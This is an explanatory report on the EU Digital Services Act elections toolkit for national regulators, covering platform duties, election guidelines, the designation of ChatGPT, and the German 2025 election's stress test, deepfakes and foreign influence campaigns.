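# The Digital Services Act elections toolkit for national Digital Services Coordinators

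## Who oversees platforms during an election, and why the toolkit was written

The DSA Elections Toolkit is a manual for the European Union's national regulators under the Digital Services Act (DSA). It lists suggested steps a regulator can take around an election to get the largest online platforms and search engines to deal better with coordinated manipulation, harassment of candidates and deceptive content made with AI. The European Board for Digital Services, on which the regulators sit, compiled it with the European Commission, the EU's executive, and published it on 21 February 2025, two days before Germany's parliamentary election. Under the DSA, regulators don't have to use the toolkit and gain no new powers from it.

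### What the largest services must do

The DSA is a 2022 EU regulation that has applied in full since 17 February 2024. It covers online intermediaries of every size but places the heaviest duties on services with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, roughly a tenth of the population. The Commission individually designates these services as "very large online platforms" or "very large online search engines". By the end of August 2026 it had designated 28, according to Xinhua's *EU puts ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox under additional regulatory requirements* (2026). They include services of Meta, Google, X and TikTok, as well as shops such as Temu and Zalando.

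Article 34 of the Act, as the law professor Peers (2026) summarises it in *Digital Services Act*, requires providers to "diligently identify, analyse and assess any systemic risks" that stem from the design, functioning or use of their service. The risks named in the law include "actual or foreseeable negative effects on civic discourse and electoral processes". Article 35 requires providers to take "reasonable, proportionate and effective" measures against the risks they find.

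Both duties concern systems more than single posts. Suppose a false rumour about polling-station opening hours spreads on a video app. Article 34 concerns whether the app's recommender system promoted the rumour, whether fake accounts could inflate its reach, and whether the company had moderators who read the language. The company makes the first assessment itself and chooses its own remedies. Independent auditors examine the result, and the Commission oversees compliance.

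### Who can enforce those duties

Only the Commission can enforce Articles 34 and 35. Article 56 of the DSA, reprinted in Prighter's *Chapter 4 (Art. 49 — 88)*, gives it "exclusive powers to supervise and enforce" the section that sets out the special duties of very large services. The Commission can demand information, open an investigation, issue preliminary findings and fine a company up to 6% of its worldwide annual turnover. Peers notes that a company can also settle by agreeing to binding commitments before the final decision.

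Each member state appoints a Digital Services Coordinator, an independent regulator that oversees the DSA in that country. The country where a company has its main EU establishment enforces the law's ordinary duties, such as handling users' reports of illegal content. For Meta and TikTok, that country is Ireland. The Commission can also enforce these duties when the service is very large. So the Coordinator of a country about to vote often has no direct enforcement power over the platforms its voters use, even on matters outside Articles 34 and 35. If it suspects that a very large service has breached the systemic-risk duties, it can ask the Commission to look into the matter under Article 65, which Prighter also reprints.

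A Coordinator outside a platform's home country may also know rather little about the platform's plans. Article 42 of the DSA, in the text published by the Council of the European Union, requires very large services to send their full risk assessments and lists of countermeasures to the Commission and the Coordinator of the home country. Everyone else gets a public version, which appears later and from which the company may remove confidential material. A regulator in Bratislava or Berlin therefore mostly has to ask what a platform has planned for next month's election.

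National authorities keep some powers of their own. The European Commission's *Ad hoc Meeting of the European Board for Digital Services* (2024) mentions orders to remove content that is illegal under national rules and orders for information about specific accounts. These orders may come from a court, the police or an election commission, and one of the Coordinator's jobs is to know which. National authorities also enforce electoral silence periods, usually against the parties and candidates who break them.

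The Board brings the Coordinators and the Commission together. It is an advisory body and cannot impose fines. The Commission consults it on enforcement, and the Board works to keep the DSA applied consistently across the EU.

A Coordinator's remaining role at election time is to inform, connect people and report. The European Board for Digital Services' *DSA Elections Toolkit for Digital Services Coordinators* (2025) describes the systemic-risk duties as the Commission's "exclusive competence" and the Coordinators' role as "not to enforce these obligations" but to raise awareness, share information and support cooperation in their own countries.

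### The 2024 election guidelines

Article 35 does not specify what counts as a reasonable measure against an election risk. The Commission partly addressed this in April 2024, before that June's European Parliament elections, in its *Commission Guidelines for providers of Very Large Online Platforms* (2024). The guidelines are recommendations, but according to a Commission press release that the European Audiovisual Observatory quotes, a platform that does not follow them must prove to the Commission that its own measures are equally effective.

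Much of the advice is organisational. The Commission wants election measures in place from one to six months before the electoral period until at least a month after the vote. It recommends that platforms set up a dedicated internal team with people who know the country and its language, link to official voting information, and test an incident procedure beforehand. Platforms should also keep contact points for national authorities and involve the Coordinator in those exchanges. Coordinators therefore had a recommended role in elections ten months before anyone published a description of how to carry it out.

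The European Commission sorted its advice on generative AI, meaning systems that produce text, images, sound or video, by what a service can do. Services that can create misleading content should make their output detectable, for instance with watermarks or metadata, especially when it concerns candidates or parties. They should base election answers on reliable sources such as the electoral authorities, quote those sources accurately and warn users that the system can be wrong. Before release, internal teams and outside experts should try to make the system fail on election topics. After release, the provider should measure the accuracy of the system's election answers and filter out prompts that break the provider's own election rules.

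Services that can *spread* such content should label deepfakes prominently and keep the label attached when other users share them. A deepfake here means an image, recording or video that AI has made or altered so that it falsely appears genuine. The Commission also asks these services to look for the watermarks that AI companies embed, share information about deceptive material with fact-checkers, and give advertisers a way to declare AI content in their advertisements.

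The measures in this part of the guidelines apply only as far as they are technically feasible, and a platform should consider the effect on political expression, parody and satire before it restricts AI content that is harmful but lawful. The measures also had a practical weakness, because a platform can read a watermark only if the maker of the AI tool put one in. In 2024 the Commission had not yet designated any standalone chatbot as a very large service, and it relied on a separate law, the AI Act, to make AI companies mark their output.

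### The draft revision of November 2026

In March 2026 the French president, Emmanuel Macron, wrote to the Commission's president, Ursula von der Leyen, to ask for an urgent update to the guidelines. Tar and Bertuzzi (2026) reported in *Macron calls for urgent update of EU digital rules guidance* that he wanted stricter controls on platform algorithms and a stronger role for member states. The European Council, where national leaders meet, also called for a swift revision. The Commission published a draft on 10 November 2026 and took comments until 23 November. Its *Targeted consultation on the draft revised election guidelines* lists five main changes, some of which build on recommendations from 2024.

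| Area | 2024 guidelines | Draft of November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Foreign manipulation | Detect and disrupt manipulation in good time; have rules against fake accounts and botnets | Detect coordinated inauthentic behaviour early and dismantle the networks behind it |
| Recommender systems | Assess their effects regularly; let outsiders test them | Assess suspicious trends before they go viral; test for manipulation before every national election; keep a record of changes made in the six months before a vote |
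| AI-generated content | Label deepfakes clearly and keep the label when users share them | The same labelling, plus fast removal of illegal deepfakes of candidates |
| Candidates | Enforce rules against impersonation | Give candidates a direct line to each platform; act quickly when someone threatens, harasses or impersonates them; treat every candidate alike |
| Reporting | Review measures after the vote and publish a version of the review, with no fixed deadline | Report to the Commission and national authorities within 30 days of the vote, and publish a version of the report |

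The lasting deepfake label is therefore less new than the Commission's presentation suggests. Fast removal is the main addition, and it covers only illegal deepfakes. Under the DSA, other EU laws and national laws define what is illegal, so a platform might have to remove a fabricated video of a candidate in one member state but only label it in another. The Commission calls the draft content-neutral and says it contains no request to delete lawful content.

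The reporting change may matter most to Coordinators. Under the 2024 text, the Commission could require a platform to share its internal post-election review in confidence, while national regulators had only what the company published. Under the draft, national authorities would receive an account of every election within a month, including in countries where no large platform has its headquarters.

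None of this applied yet in early December 2026, when the 2024 guidelines were still in force. On 19 November the European Board for Digital Services (2026) said it expected adoption before the end of the year, but the Commission had not announced it by 5 December. The final wording could still differ from the draft.

### ChatGPT becomes a search engine

On 31 August 2026 the Commission designated ChatGPT as a very large online search engine, making it the first AI chatbot to come under the DSA (Schumacher, 2026, *EU puts ChatGPT, Reddit and Roblox under stricter rules*). OpenAI had reported around 159 million monthly users in the EU, more than three times the threshold for designation, according to Burges Salmon's *When a Chatbot Becomes a Search Engine*. Xinhua reported that the Commission classed ChatGPT as a search engine because it responds to users' prompts and queries, including by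 searching the web. Reddit and Roblox, designated the same day, count as platforms because their users publish material to one another.

OpenAI has until January 2027 to comply with the additional duties, and the European Commission's *Commission designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox under Digital Services Act* lists electoral processes among the risks the company must assess and reduce. The advice for services that create content now fits the company most closely. For example, ChatGPT might invent an answer when a voter asks where to vote. OpenAI will have to assess that kind of risk under Article 34 and address it under Article 35, and only the Commission can enforce those duties.

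The Commission could already act on AI tools inside designated platforms before it designated ChatGPT. On 26 January 2026 it opened an investigation of X over the risks of deploying its AI tool Grok on the platform, based partly on Articles 34 and 35, according to eucrim's *Overview of the Latest Developments Under the Digital Services Act*. The designation of ChatGPT extends the same duties to a standalone chatbot. They don't apply to other standalone chatbots until the Commission designates those too.

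### From Romania to the toolkit

The toolkit predates both developments. The Board prepared it in the months after a crisis over Romania's presidential election. On 24 November 2024 Călin Georgescu, a far-right outsider who had campaigned heavily on TikTok, unexpectedly won the first round. Romanian authorities then declassified intelligence documents that described a coordinated campaign on the platform, and on 6 December the Constitutional Court annulled the election. Democracy Reporting International, a Berlin-based organisation that studies elections, wrote that the affair put the DSA's ability to protect a fair online debate under "intense scrutiny".

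The Board held an emergency meeting on the day of the annulment, where Coordinators, the Commission and observers discussed TikTok's obligations to Romanian voters under the DSA. According to the European Commission's account of the meeting, the Commission had ordered TikTok to preserve data relating to national elections in the EU between 24 November 2024 and 31 March 2025, a period that would include the German vote. It had also sent the company an urgent request for information about the declassified material. The Coordinators had no power to make either demand under the systemic-risk rules.

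Later that month the Commission opened formal proceedings against TikTok over election risks. According to eucrim, they were still open in early 2026. An investigation can lead to a fine or force a company to change its practices, but at that speed it does little for a campaign that lasts a few weeks. A regulator that wants a platform to act differently before polling day has to use other means, most of which depend on having met the right people in advance.

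On 24 January 2025 the Board heard that its Working Group 4, which deals with the integrity of the information space, was drafting an elections toolkit, according to the European Commission's *Eleventh Meeting of the European Board for Digital Services* (2025). The annulment of the Romanian vote made the subject urgent, though saying it caused the toolkit would go too far. The toolkit's introduction refers to the experience of 2024 as a whole, when Coordinators were becoming steadily more involved in elections, and does not single out the Romanian vote.

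Slovakia's Council for Media Services led the drafting, with contributions from the Italian, French, German, Irish and Estonian Coordinators. The French and Irish bodies regulate media, the Estonian one protects consumers, and the German one, the Bundesnetzagentur, also oversees electricity, gas, telecommunications, post and railways. Dealing with candidates and fact-checkers was not routine for a regulator like the Bundesnetzagentur, which may help explain why the Coordinators wanted to pool what they had learned.

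The toolkit has little legal force. In the disclaimer, the European Board for Digital Services attributes it to the members of Working Group 4, in cooperation with the Commission's services, and says it "should not be considered as representing the official position of the European Commission". Its positions also do not prejudge later enforcement by the Commission, the Board or the Coordinators, so a platform cannot defend itself by citing a round table that went well. The toolkit describes its contents as a "menu" of optional activities for each country to adapt, and a Coordinator that uses none of them breaks no rule. The working group published the menu but kept the specific examples and case studies behind it for the regulators' internal use.

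## What the toolkit tells Coordinators to do

The 2025 edition contains thirteen tools in four areas: relations with the people and organisations involved in an election, communication and media literacy, monitoring and analysis, and incident response. For most of them, the European Board for Digital Services describes an action a Coordinator "may" or "could" take and the best time to take it.

| Tool | Before | Election day | After | Between elections |
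|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.1 Establishing connections | ✓ | | | |
| 1.2 Engaging platforms and search engines | ✓ | | | |
| 1.3 Pre-election round tables | ✓ | | | |
| 2.1 Information for voters | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | |
| 2.2 Guidance for candidates | ✓ | | ✓ | ✓ |
| 2.3 Media literacy campaigns | ✓ | | ✓ | ✓ |
| 3.1 Research and data access | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ |
| 3.2 Monitoring political advertising | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | |
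| 3.3 Lessons learnt and reporting | | | ✓ | ✓ |
| 4.1 Incident protocols and networks | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ |
| 4.2 Access to escalation channels | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | |
| 4.3 Stress tests | ✓ | | | |
| 4.4 Responding to complaints | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | |

The work before an election follows the official calendar: the announcement of the vote, the publication of candidate lists, the start of the campaign and the silence period. The Board advises Coordinators to stay involved until the authorities announce the official results or, where national law provides for court review of the election, until that review ends. A vote can still be annulled after polling day, as Romania's had been.

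### Contacts, platforms and round tables

A Coordinator first works out who is involved in the election. The Board's list includes the electoral authority, police and security bodies, ministries, the regulators of opinion polls and campaign finance, party campaign teams, platforms, researchers and international observers. It also includes the regional hub of the European Digital Media Observatory, an EU-funded network that studies and counters disinformation. The Board recommends using suitable existing networks to save time.

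Part of this work is to establish who in the country can issue removal and information orders. Article 9 of the DSA, reprinted in Prighter's *Chapter 2 (Art. 4 — 10) — Liability of Providers of Intermediary Services*, requires a company that receives a removal order to tell the authority without undue delay whether and when it acted. Article 10 sets a similar requirement for information orders. The power to issue either order comes from national law or other EU law, so the responsible body differs between countries. A company can receive a removal order even when it is not liable for the content, according to recital 25 in Hannes Snellman's *Chapter II*. National practice is not yet settled, and the European Board for Digital Services' *Annual Work Plan* for the year to late 2026 includes more work on a common understanding of both types of order.

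Once the authorities have announced an election, the Coordinator can write to the platforms with the timetable, the national rules and any plans for voter education. The Board also considers this the time to discuss gaps in a platform's measures and whether those measures work in the local language. The exchange should help the platform understand the country and the Coordinator understand the platform's plans, though the platform doesn't have to disclose more than it wants to.

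Round tables are the same conversation with a larger group. Platforms describe the measures they have in place or plan, and the Commission, national authorities, academics and civil society groups can question them and raise local concerns. According to the Board, the meeting "heightens scrutiny, transparency and accountability". How far it does so depends on what happens afterwards, and the published description contains no advice to record or publish what each platform promised.

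The toolkit also helps with the question of Coordinators' authority, according to White & Case's *European Commission Publishes ‘DSA Elections Toolkit’*, a law firm's analysis of the 2025 edition. Coordinators wanted to help supervise platforms' election work in their own countries, although the DSA reserves the relevant powers to the Commission. The firm takes the joint publication as a sign that the Commission supports them, and expects Coordinators to play an "increasingly proactive and interventionist role". "Interventionist" is a strong word for a text in which Coordinators mostly ask platforms questions, but the firm's reading gets some support from the part that the Board keeps internal, which includes guidance on gathering evidence for DSA enforcement.

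### Voters and candidates

Platforms usually run their own voter information, such as banners, pop-ups and links to the electoral authority's website. The Coordinator should tell platforms which official sources to promote and, where necessary, put them in touch with the authority that runs the election. Voters should then be able to find correct polling hours and, after the count, official results. The platform still decides what to display and how prominently.

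The Board suggests an information pack for candidates. It would explain how to report content they believe is illegal, how to complain to a platform and appeal against its decision, how to reach the Coordinator during the campaign, and what the DSA requires of very large services. Reports of illegal content go through "notice and action", the reporting mechanism that the DSA requires platforms to provide. A Coordinator that also oversees the EU's regulation on political advertising can add guidance on those rules. The Board does not recommend the pack for election day, by which time candidates should already know how to report content.

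Media literacy campaigns run all year except on election day. The Coordinator mainly promotes campaigns that other organisations have started. The Board singles out first-time voters, typically secondary-school students, and proposes that researchers and teachers work together on courses about critical thinking and politics. It also encourages teaching people to recognise expected false stories or manipulation techniques before they encounter them, for example through a game. The published text includes no way to measure whether these activities work.

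### Research, advertising and reports

In the third area, the Coordinator's main job is to get people to use the information that the DSA obliges large services to publish about themselves. The material includes yearly risk assessments, audit reports and a public database of platforms' stated reasons for removing or restricting content. A Coordinator with enough staff can also evaluate how well particular measures work during an election, but the Board keeps its methodologies for internal use.

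Article 40 gives researchers who study systemic risks two ways to get data from very large services. They can ask a service for access to data that is public on its site. To get non-public data, they must first become "vetted researchers". The Coordinator of the country where the service has its main EU establishment decides whether to grant that status, though researchers can apply through the Coordinator in their own country. The Board wants Coordinators to publicise both routes and help applicants, and it is working on a common approach to assessing applications. A team that needs non-public data for a campaign lasting a few weeks will have to apply long before the campaign starts.

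Article 39 requires very large services to keep a public library of the advertisements they carry, and the political advertising regulation requires information about who paid for a political advertisement and how the advertiser chose its audience. Issue advertisements are harder to classify, because an advertisement about rents or migration may name no party and still aim to sway voters. The Board suggests that Coordinators help researchers and civil society groups keep a list of such issues and share it with parties, advertising publishers and platforms. The list is a non-binding guide to recognising these advertisements.

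The libraries may become easier to use. In November 2026 the European Board for Digital Services welcomed a commitment by the Commission to draft guidelines on their structure, although the Board was discussing online scams, not elections.

After the vote, a Coordinator can publish a report on what it did and learned. It may send platforms a questionnaire about their measures and compare the answers with the experience of fact-checkers, researchers and authorities, to avoid relying only on the platforms' assessments of themselves. The toolkit gives the Coordinator no means to require a reply.

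### Preparing for incidents

In the fourth area, the Coordinator has to decide which of its staff will handle urgent reports and who will cover for them. It also sets up or joins a network of authorities, academics and civil society groups that can monitor the campaign and flag problems. The Board suggests asking these groups to keep records of their exchanges with platforms.

The toolkit advises Coordinators to find out whether the Rapid Response System, which they do not run, is active for the coming election and who takes part. The system belongs to the Code of Conduct on Disinformation, a set of voluntary commitments by platforms and other organisations. For a limited period around an election, fact-checkers and civil society groups that have signed the code can report urgent posts or accounts directly to the platforms that have signed it. The platforms judge each report by their own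 policies, according to the Commission's European Democracy Shield, a strategy from November 2025. Democracy Reporting International, which co-chairs the code's working group on elections, has used the system.

Coordinators can set up their own escalation channels, which are fixed routes for urgent messages, with other state bodies and "if possible" with platforms. Preparing for this involves identifying the relevant institutions, checking their legal mandates and finding out whether they are able to deal with platforms. Some institutions may need training first.

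A stress test tries out these arrangements shortly before the election. Authorities, civil society groups and platform staff work through a scenario based on past incidents or expected threats and look for gaps in their joint response. The exercise can last from two hours to a whole day and can be part of a round table. The Board's main requirement is that people take part actively instead of listening to presentations. Each Coordinator decides whether a test is needed.

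Complaints are the most formal of the four incident tools. Article 53, which Prighter reprints, lets users complain to the Coordinator in their own country that a service has broken the DSA. The Coordinator assesses the complaint and, where appropriate, sends it to the Coordinator of the country where the service is established. Ireland's regulator passes complaints about Articles 33 to 42, which include the systemic-risk duties, to the Commission, according to Coimisiún na Meán's *Digital Services Act complaints process*. Users can't use Article 53 merely to dispute a platform's decision to remove or keep a post, according to the Malta Communications Authority's *DSA Complaint Handling*. Many voters will therefore send complaints to the wrong authority. The Board's remedy is a procedure for busy periods and a published list of which authority handles what.

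Snap elections leave no time to use every tool in the toolkit. For these elections, the Board puts platforms' preparedness and incident response first, and names four tools as the most crucial: establishing connections, incident protocols, escalation channels and complaints. Round tables and stress tests are not among them, presumably because they take time to organise. The German Coordinator nevertheless held both around the snap election of February 2025, according to Democracy Reporting International.

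### What the toolkit contains on AI

None of the thirteen tools deals specifically with AI. The European Board for Digital Services mentions it in four places in the 2025 edition, all in the summary or the introductions to the areas. In the summary, the Board lists impersonation and other deceptive uses of AI-generated content among the risks platforms should reduce. Under communication, it suggests telling candidates about the help available if someone targets them with manipulated images, voice recordings or deepfakes. Under monitoring, it repeats advice from the election guidelines that platforms should give researchers the tools to study AI models. Under incident response, it restates that platforms should react quickly to manipulation, including deepfakes of candidates.

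The detailed descriptions do not develop these points. For instance, the proposed pack for candidates covers how to report illegal content but not how to show that a recording is fake.

The toolkit has no separate tool for AI, and there is a reasonable case for this. A Coordinator dealing with a deepfake needs the same contacts as it would for a crudely edited photograph, and needs to know who can issue orders in either case. But somebody has to establish quickly that a convincing recording is false, and the public text doesn't cover who that should be.

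Chatbots are a larger gap. The 2025 edition does not cover AI systems that give voters wrong answers, and its list of contacts does not mention AI companies. The list does include very large search engines, a category that has included ChatGPT since August 2026, so a Coordinator following it would now invite OpenAI. In the Democracy Shield, the Commission also promised separate guidance on the responsible use of AI in electoral processes and said it would encourage political parties to make voluntary commitments.

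### An invented example: a deepfake three days before the vote

Suppose that three days before a parliamentary election, an AI-generated video in which a candidate appears to offer money for votes spreads on a platform. The platform has its EU headquarters in Ireland, and the election is in another member state.

The campaign team calls the Coordinator, whose number is in the information pack. The Coordinator tells the team to report the video to the platform at once, as both illegal content and a breach of the platform's rules, and to save links and copies. It then alerts the platform through its escalation channel, informs the electoral authority, and checks whether the Rapid Response System is active, so that a fact-checker with access can flag the video as well. These steps might take an hour if the contacts exist, or most of Thursday if they don't, after which other people make the decisions.

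| Aim | Who can decide | What the Coordinator can do |
|---|---|---|
| Remove the video as illegal | The platform, or a court or authority with the power to issue an order | Find the right authority and pass on the facts |
| Remove or label it under the platform's rules | The platform | Alert the platform and ask how it will apply its rules |
| Identify the uploader | A court, the police or another authority with the power to order information | Refer the case |
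| Publish a correction | The candidate, fact-checkers or, on voting matters, the electoral authority | Put them in touch with the platform |
| Investigate whether the recommender system spread the video | The Commission | Send evidence and request an assessment under Article 65 |

A Coordinator could issue the removal order itself only if national law gave it that power.

The case is harder if the video is deceptive but lawful in that country. A court then has no basis for ordering its removal, and the platform's rules determine whether it stays up, carries a label or reaches fewer people. The Coordinator can ask the company to apply those rules, but it cannot order the company to remove, label or stop recommending the video, or demand figures on how many voters saw it. It also has reason not to push too hard, because a state regulator that presses a company to suppress lawful material about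 a candidate could seem to be interfering in the election.

Voters may complain under Article 53 that the platform ignored its duties. The Coordinator would have to forward such complaints to the Irish Coordinator or the Commission, and neither is likely to reach a decision by Sunday. If a silence period starts on Saturday, the candidate may not be able to campaign against the video. After the vote, the Coordinator can question the platform about its response and send what it has gathered to the Commission.

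In November 2026, the European Commission proposed changes to the election guidelines that would speed up Thursday's first steps but include no call to remove a lawful video.

### The 2.0 edition and the planned incident protocol

In the Democracy Shield, the Commission announced an update of the toolkit. It wanted the update to draw on experience from recent elections and to cover "particular phenomena", such as disinformation that reaches EU citizens living abroad during election periods. The Board adopted the resulting 2.0 edition in 2026.

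The European Board for Digital Services describes the changes in general terms on the Commission's page for the toolkit, last updated on 25 September 2026, but does not list which tools it added or changed. The new edition adds practical measures to help Coordinators assess election risks better, streamline their preparations and respond faster to incidents. The Board includes AI-driven manipulation among the risks. Coordinators had regularly used the first edition to organise round tables, gather information on platforms' election measures and cooperate with the companies.

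In the Democracy Shield, the Commission separately said it would prepare a "DSA incidents and crisis protocol" with the Board for incidents too large for one country. The protocol should help authorities coordinate and react swiftly to large information operations, including those that cross borders, and work alongside the EU's existing plan for cyber crises. Jahangir (2025), in *EU's Democracy Shield Prioritizes Coordination with Tech Firms Over Enforcement*, counted the protocol among the strategy's most concrete proposals, but judged that the strategy as a whole relied more on coordination and voluntary measures than on enforcement.

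The Commission cites Article 48 of the DSA as the procedure for drawing up the protocol. That article provides for voluntary crisis protocols in extraordinary circumstances that affect public security or public health. A coordinated operation across several countries might meet that description, but the single video in the example probably would not. The protocol could still cover lesser incidents, as its working title suggests, but that depends on the final text. The European Board for Digital Services was still discussing the protocol's development on 19 November 2026, a year after the announcement. In the meantime, Coordinators have to rely on national protocols, which the Board has offered to help them set up.

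## The German federal election of February 2025

Germany's Coordinator, the Bundesnetzagentur, held its election round table on 24 January 2025 and its stress test on 31 January. The Board published the toolkit on 21 February, two days before the vote on 23 February. The agency was one of the toolkit's contributors, and in January it tried out methods that the Board's working group was still writing up.

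The Bundesnetzagentur had to work quickly. The governing coalition collapsed in early November 2024, and on 27 December the federal president set the election date. On 7 January the agency discussed the election with X, according to the list of meetings in its *Activity report 2025* (2026). By polling day it had held two separate meetings each with X, Google, Microsoft, Meta and TikTok, the last of them four days before the vote.

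### The round table and the stress test

The Bundesnetzagentur and the Commission held the round table in Berlin with representatives of Google, LinkedIn, Meta, Microsoft, Snapchat, TikTok and X, as well as national authorities and civil society groups. The participants discussed which breaches of the DSA might occur during the campaign and what the companies would do about them. Klaus Müller, the agency's president and at the time also acting head of its DSA unit, said he took the platforms "at their word". According to the Bundesnetzagentur (2025), he promised to report any breaches to the Commission, such as a platform failing to remove illegal content or unfairly blocking accounts.

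Müller had already tried to lower expectations. In a radio interview on 9 January, he said that the DSA "does not provide mechanisms for preventive intervention". He said authorities could investigate past events and then, if necessary, impose penalties, and he called this a fundamental dilemma in a constitutional democracy. *The DSA Alone Won't Save Democracy*, a brief by Alvarado Rincón that Democracy Reporting International published in April 2025, quotes the interview.

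That fairly describes what a regulator can do about individual posts, but it understates what the Act does, which is to leave prevention largely to the companies by requiring them to reduce foreseeable election risks.

The German authorities requested the stress test, Euronews (2025) reported. The Commission had run a similar exercise before the 2024 European Parliament elections, but this was the first for a national election, according to a Commission spokesman cited by ThePrint. The companies' senior compliance officers were among those invited.

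Two days before the test, Müller described the plan to the digital committee of the Bundestag, the German parliament. He compared it loosely to the stress tests that regulators introduced for banks after the financial crisis. *Protokollauszug der 80. Sitzung* (2025), the minutes of the meeting, includes two of his possible scenarios. In the first, an illegal and defamatory post about a leading candidate appears on the Saturday morning before the vote. A media regulator, the federal police, a civil society group or a party notices it, and everyone responsible needs the right telephone numbers and e-mail addresses to get it taken down within hours. In the second, a platform has blocked a party's account, perhaps because someone hacked it, and has to restore it just as fast.

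Alvarado Rincón, citing the news site Euractiv, lists four kinds of scenario for the test: manipulation with deepfakes, coordinated fake accounts, online incitement to violence, and harassment meant to silence people.

Afterwards Müller announced that the Coordinator was "well prepared", citing the division of tasks among national authorities and the communication paths now in place (Bundesnetzagentur, 2025). He said of the platforms only that they knew the requirements of the DSA and of German election law. Neither the agency nor the Commission published criteria for passing, response times or results by platform, so outsiders could not tell whether a company had restored the blocked account in twenty minutes or had not found the right person to ask. The EU's bank stress tests, by contrast, end with published results for each bank.

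The exercise probably helped people make contacts, which was much of its purpose. The Coordinator also got the companies to attend. The same week, X, TikTok and Meta all declined the digital committee's invitation for 29 January, saying they were busy and had received too little notice. The committee's chair, Tabea Rößner, said it had given the usual notice. Renate Nikolay, a senior Commission official, told the same meeting that every platform had come to the round table, even X, which had left the EU's disinformation code after Elon Musk bought the company. The companies may have attended because the Commission, which can fine them, was a co-host.

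Nikolay also said that in the weeks after the test, the German hub of the European Digital Media Observatory would send reports on the online campaign to the Bundesnetzagentur and the Commission, at first every three days and then daily as the vote approached.

### AI content and foreign influence in the campaign

In December 2025 Germany summoned the Russian ambassador and formally blamed Russia for an influence campaign known as Storm-1516. A government spokesman, citing the intelligence services' analysis, said the campaign had spread fake investigative reports, deepfake image sequences, fake news websites and fabricated witness statements, according to The Atlanta Journal-Constitution's *Germany summons Russian ambassador over alleged sabotage, cyberattacks and election interference* (2025). Its targets included Robert Habeck, the Greens' lead candidate, and Friedrich Merz, the conservative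 candidate for chancellor. commonspace.eu's *Germany accuses Russia of cyberattacks and disinformation campaign* adds that two days before the election the government warned voters about fake videos of ballot papers being manipulated and said it had indications that a Russian campaign was behind them.

NewsGuard, a company that rates the reliability of news sites, found that the fake news sites mainly published AI-written text based on articles from right-wing and pro-Russian outlets, according to VSquare. The operators mixed false stories into this material. Most of the sites dated from late 2024, before the Bundesnetzagentur's round table.

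The government has said who it believes ran the campaign, but its attribution doesn't show how many voters saw or believed the material. As Alvarado Rincón notes, polls before the election suggested no major swings, and the result confirmed them. This makes a large late effect unlikely, though it doesn't rule out a small one.

German political actors also used AI. *A new face of political advertising?*, by Geise, Luther and colleagues, examined Instagram posts by the major parties and their youth organisations from the last six weeks of the campaign. It found that the far-right Alternative für Deutschland (AfD) used synthetic images significantly more than the other parties. A larger study, Democracy Reporting International's *The AfD on Facebook*, covers more than 53,000 posts from 1 December 2024 to 17 February 2025 by over 950 accounts affiliated with the AfD. The posts included AI-generated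 propaganda, stories of national crisis and frequent attacks on the Christian Democrats.

The Institute for Strategic Dialogue, which studies extremism and disinformation, counted 883 posts with AI-generated content from German far-right accounts for its report *The use of generative AI by the German Far Right* (2025). The count starts in April 2023, so it is not a total for the campaign.

A party's AI-generated picture of an imaginary crowd poses a different problem from a forged witness in a Russian video. The picture is usually lawful and the party posts it under its own name, so the main question for a platform is whether to label it. None of these studies measured whether such images changed anyone's vote.

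The University of Copenhagen's *AfD dominated TikTok in the German election* reports on an analysis of about 48,000 campaign videos, in which the AfD was the most visible party in hashtags on every day of the period studied. Hashtags are an imperfect measure, because a party's opponents use its name too. The Centre for Media Pluralism and Media Freedom's *Germany 2026* (2026) describes hundreds of "murky accounts" on TikTok that impersonated official party channels or spread political content. Impersonation on that scale is close to what participants in the stress test had rehearsed a few weeks earlier.

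It is harder to establish how well the platforms responded. In their risk assessments, they said they had effective measures against most of the risks they identified. Quaritsch's *How has the DSA performed in protecting election integrity?* contrasts this claim with outside reports that relevant profiles lacked election labels and that some political advertisements on Facebook contained disinformation or hate speech. Quaritsch considers the available data too incomplete to show whether such failures broke the law.

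Researchers outside a platform can study its moderation by counting the posts that disappear. *PoliTok-DE* (2025) collected 1,066,769 political TikTok posts published between 13 January and 30 April 2025, and checked in June 2026 which were still online. A missing post is weak evidence of moderation, however, since users also delete their own videos.

Shortly before the election, the EU turned its disinformation code into a code of conduct under the DSA. According to Alvarado Rincón, the platforms that had signed it cut their commitments by 31% when this happened, and their commitments to support fact-checkers by 64%. Meta had ended its fact-checking programme in the United States in January, but Nikolay told the Bundestag that the company had confirmed it would keep working with fact-checkers in Europe. She said Google had withdrawn from its specific fact-checking commitments.

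### The Commission's questions to X

Musk used X to campaign for the AfD and in early January interviewed its leader, Alice Weidel, live on the platform. The DSA does not forbid a platform's owner from supporting a party, but the Commission was concerned that X might have changed its recommender system to favour one.

On 17 January 2025 it took three steps within an investigation of X that it had opened in 2023. Alvarado Rincón lists them:

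- X had to hand over internal documents about its recommender system and any recent changes to it.
- It had to preserve documents about changes to its algorithms between 17 January and 31 December 2025.
- It had to give the Commission access to some of its technical interfaces, so that officials could examine content moderation and how accounts go viral.

Outside evidence could raise suspicion but not settle the matter. *Political Biases on X before the 2025 German Federal Election* (2025) reports differences in how much exposure and engagement the parties' content received. It also covers more than fifty polls that users had run on X since the coalition collapsed. On average, the AfD received 44% in these polls, the Greens 38%, the Christian Democrats 12% and the Social Democrats 6%, while conventional polls had the Christian Democrats about eight points ahead of the AfD. The paper stresses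 that polls on X are not representative. A user base that leans towards the AfD could produce such numbers even if the algorithm did not favour the party, and distinguishing between these explanations requires the internal records that the Commission had requested.

The investigation produced no finding on this point before the vote or for a long time afterwards. In December 2025 the Commission fined X €120 million over its advertising library, its refusal to give researchers data and the deceptive design of its account verification. When Quaritsch later reviewed the DSA's record, the part of the case about information manipulation was still open, and the Commission had not published a decision on any platform's handling of election risks.

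### Democracy Reporting International's lawsuit

Researchers who wanted to study X during the campaign had to ask the company for its public data under Article 40. Democracy Reporting International first requested data for a project on elections in April 2024. X twice asked for more information, announced a review in July and confirmed its refusal in late November.

The organisation applied again on 22 January 2025, this time only for the German election, and went to court on 4 February. Two days later a judge in Berlin ordered X to provide immediate and unrestricted access to all its public data until 25 February. X objected on 13 February, but the access period ended before the court heard the objection.

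On 13 May the court revoked its order. According to Berlin Regional Court II's *Ruling on Case No. 41 O 140/25 ev* (2025), the case had not been urgent enough for an injunction, because the organisation had waited more than two months after the refusal before suing and had known since November that an early election was coming. The judges left open whether the organisation had a right to the data, and ordered it to pay the costs. Heise online's *Data access for researchers* reported that X did not have to hand over any data in this case.

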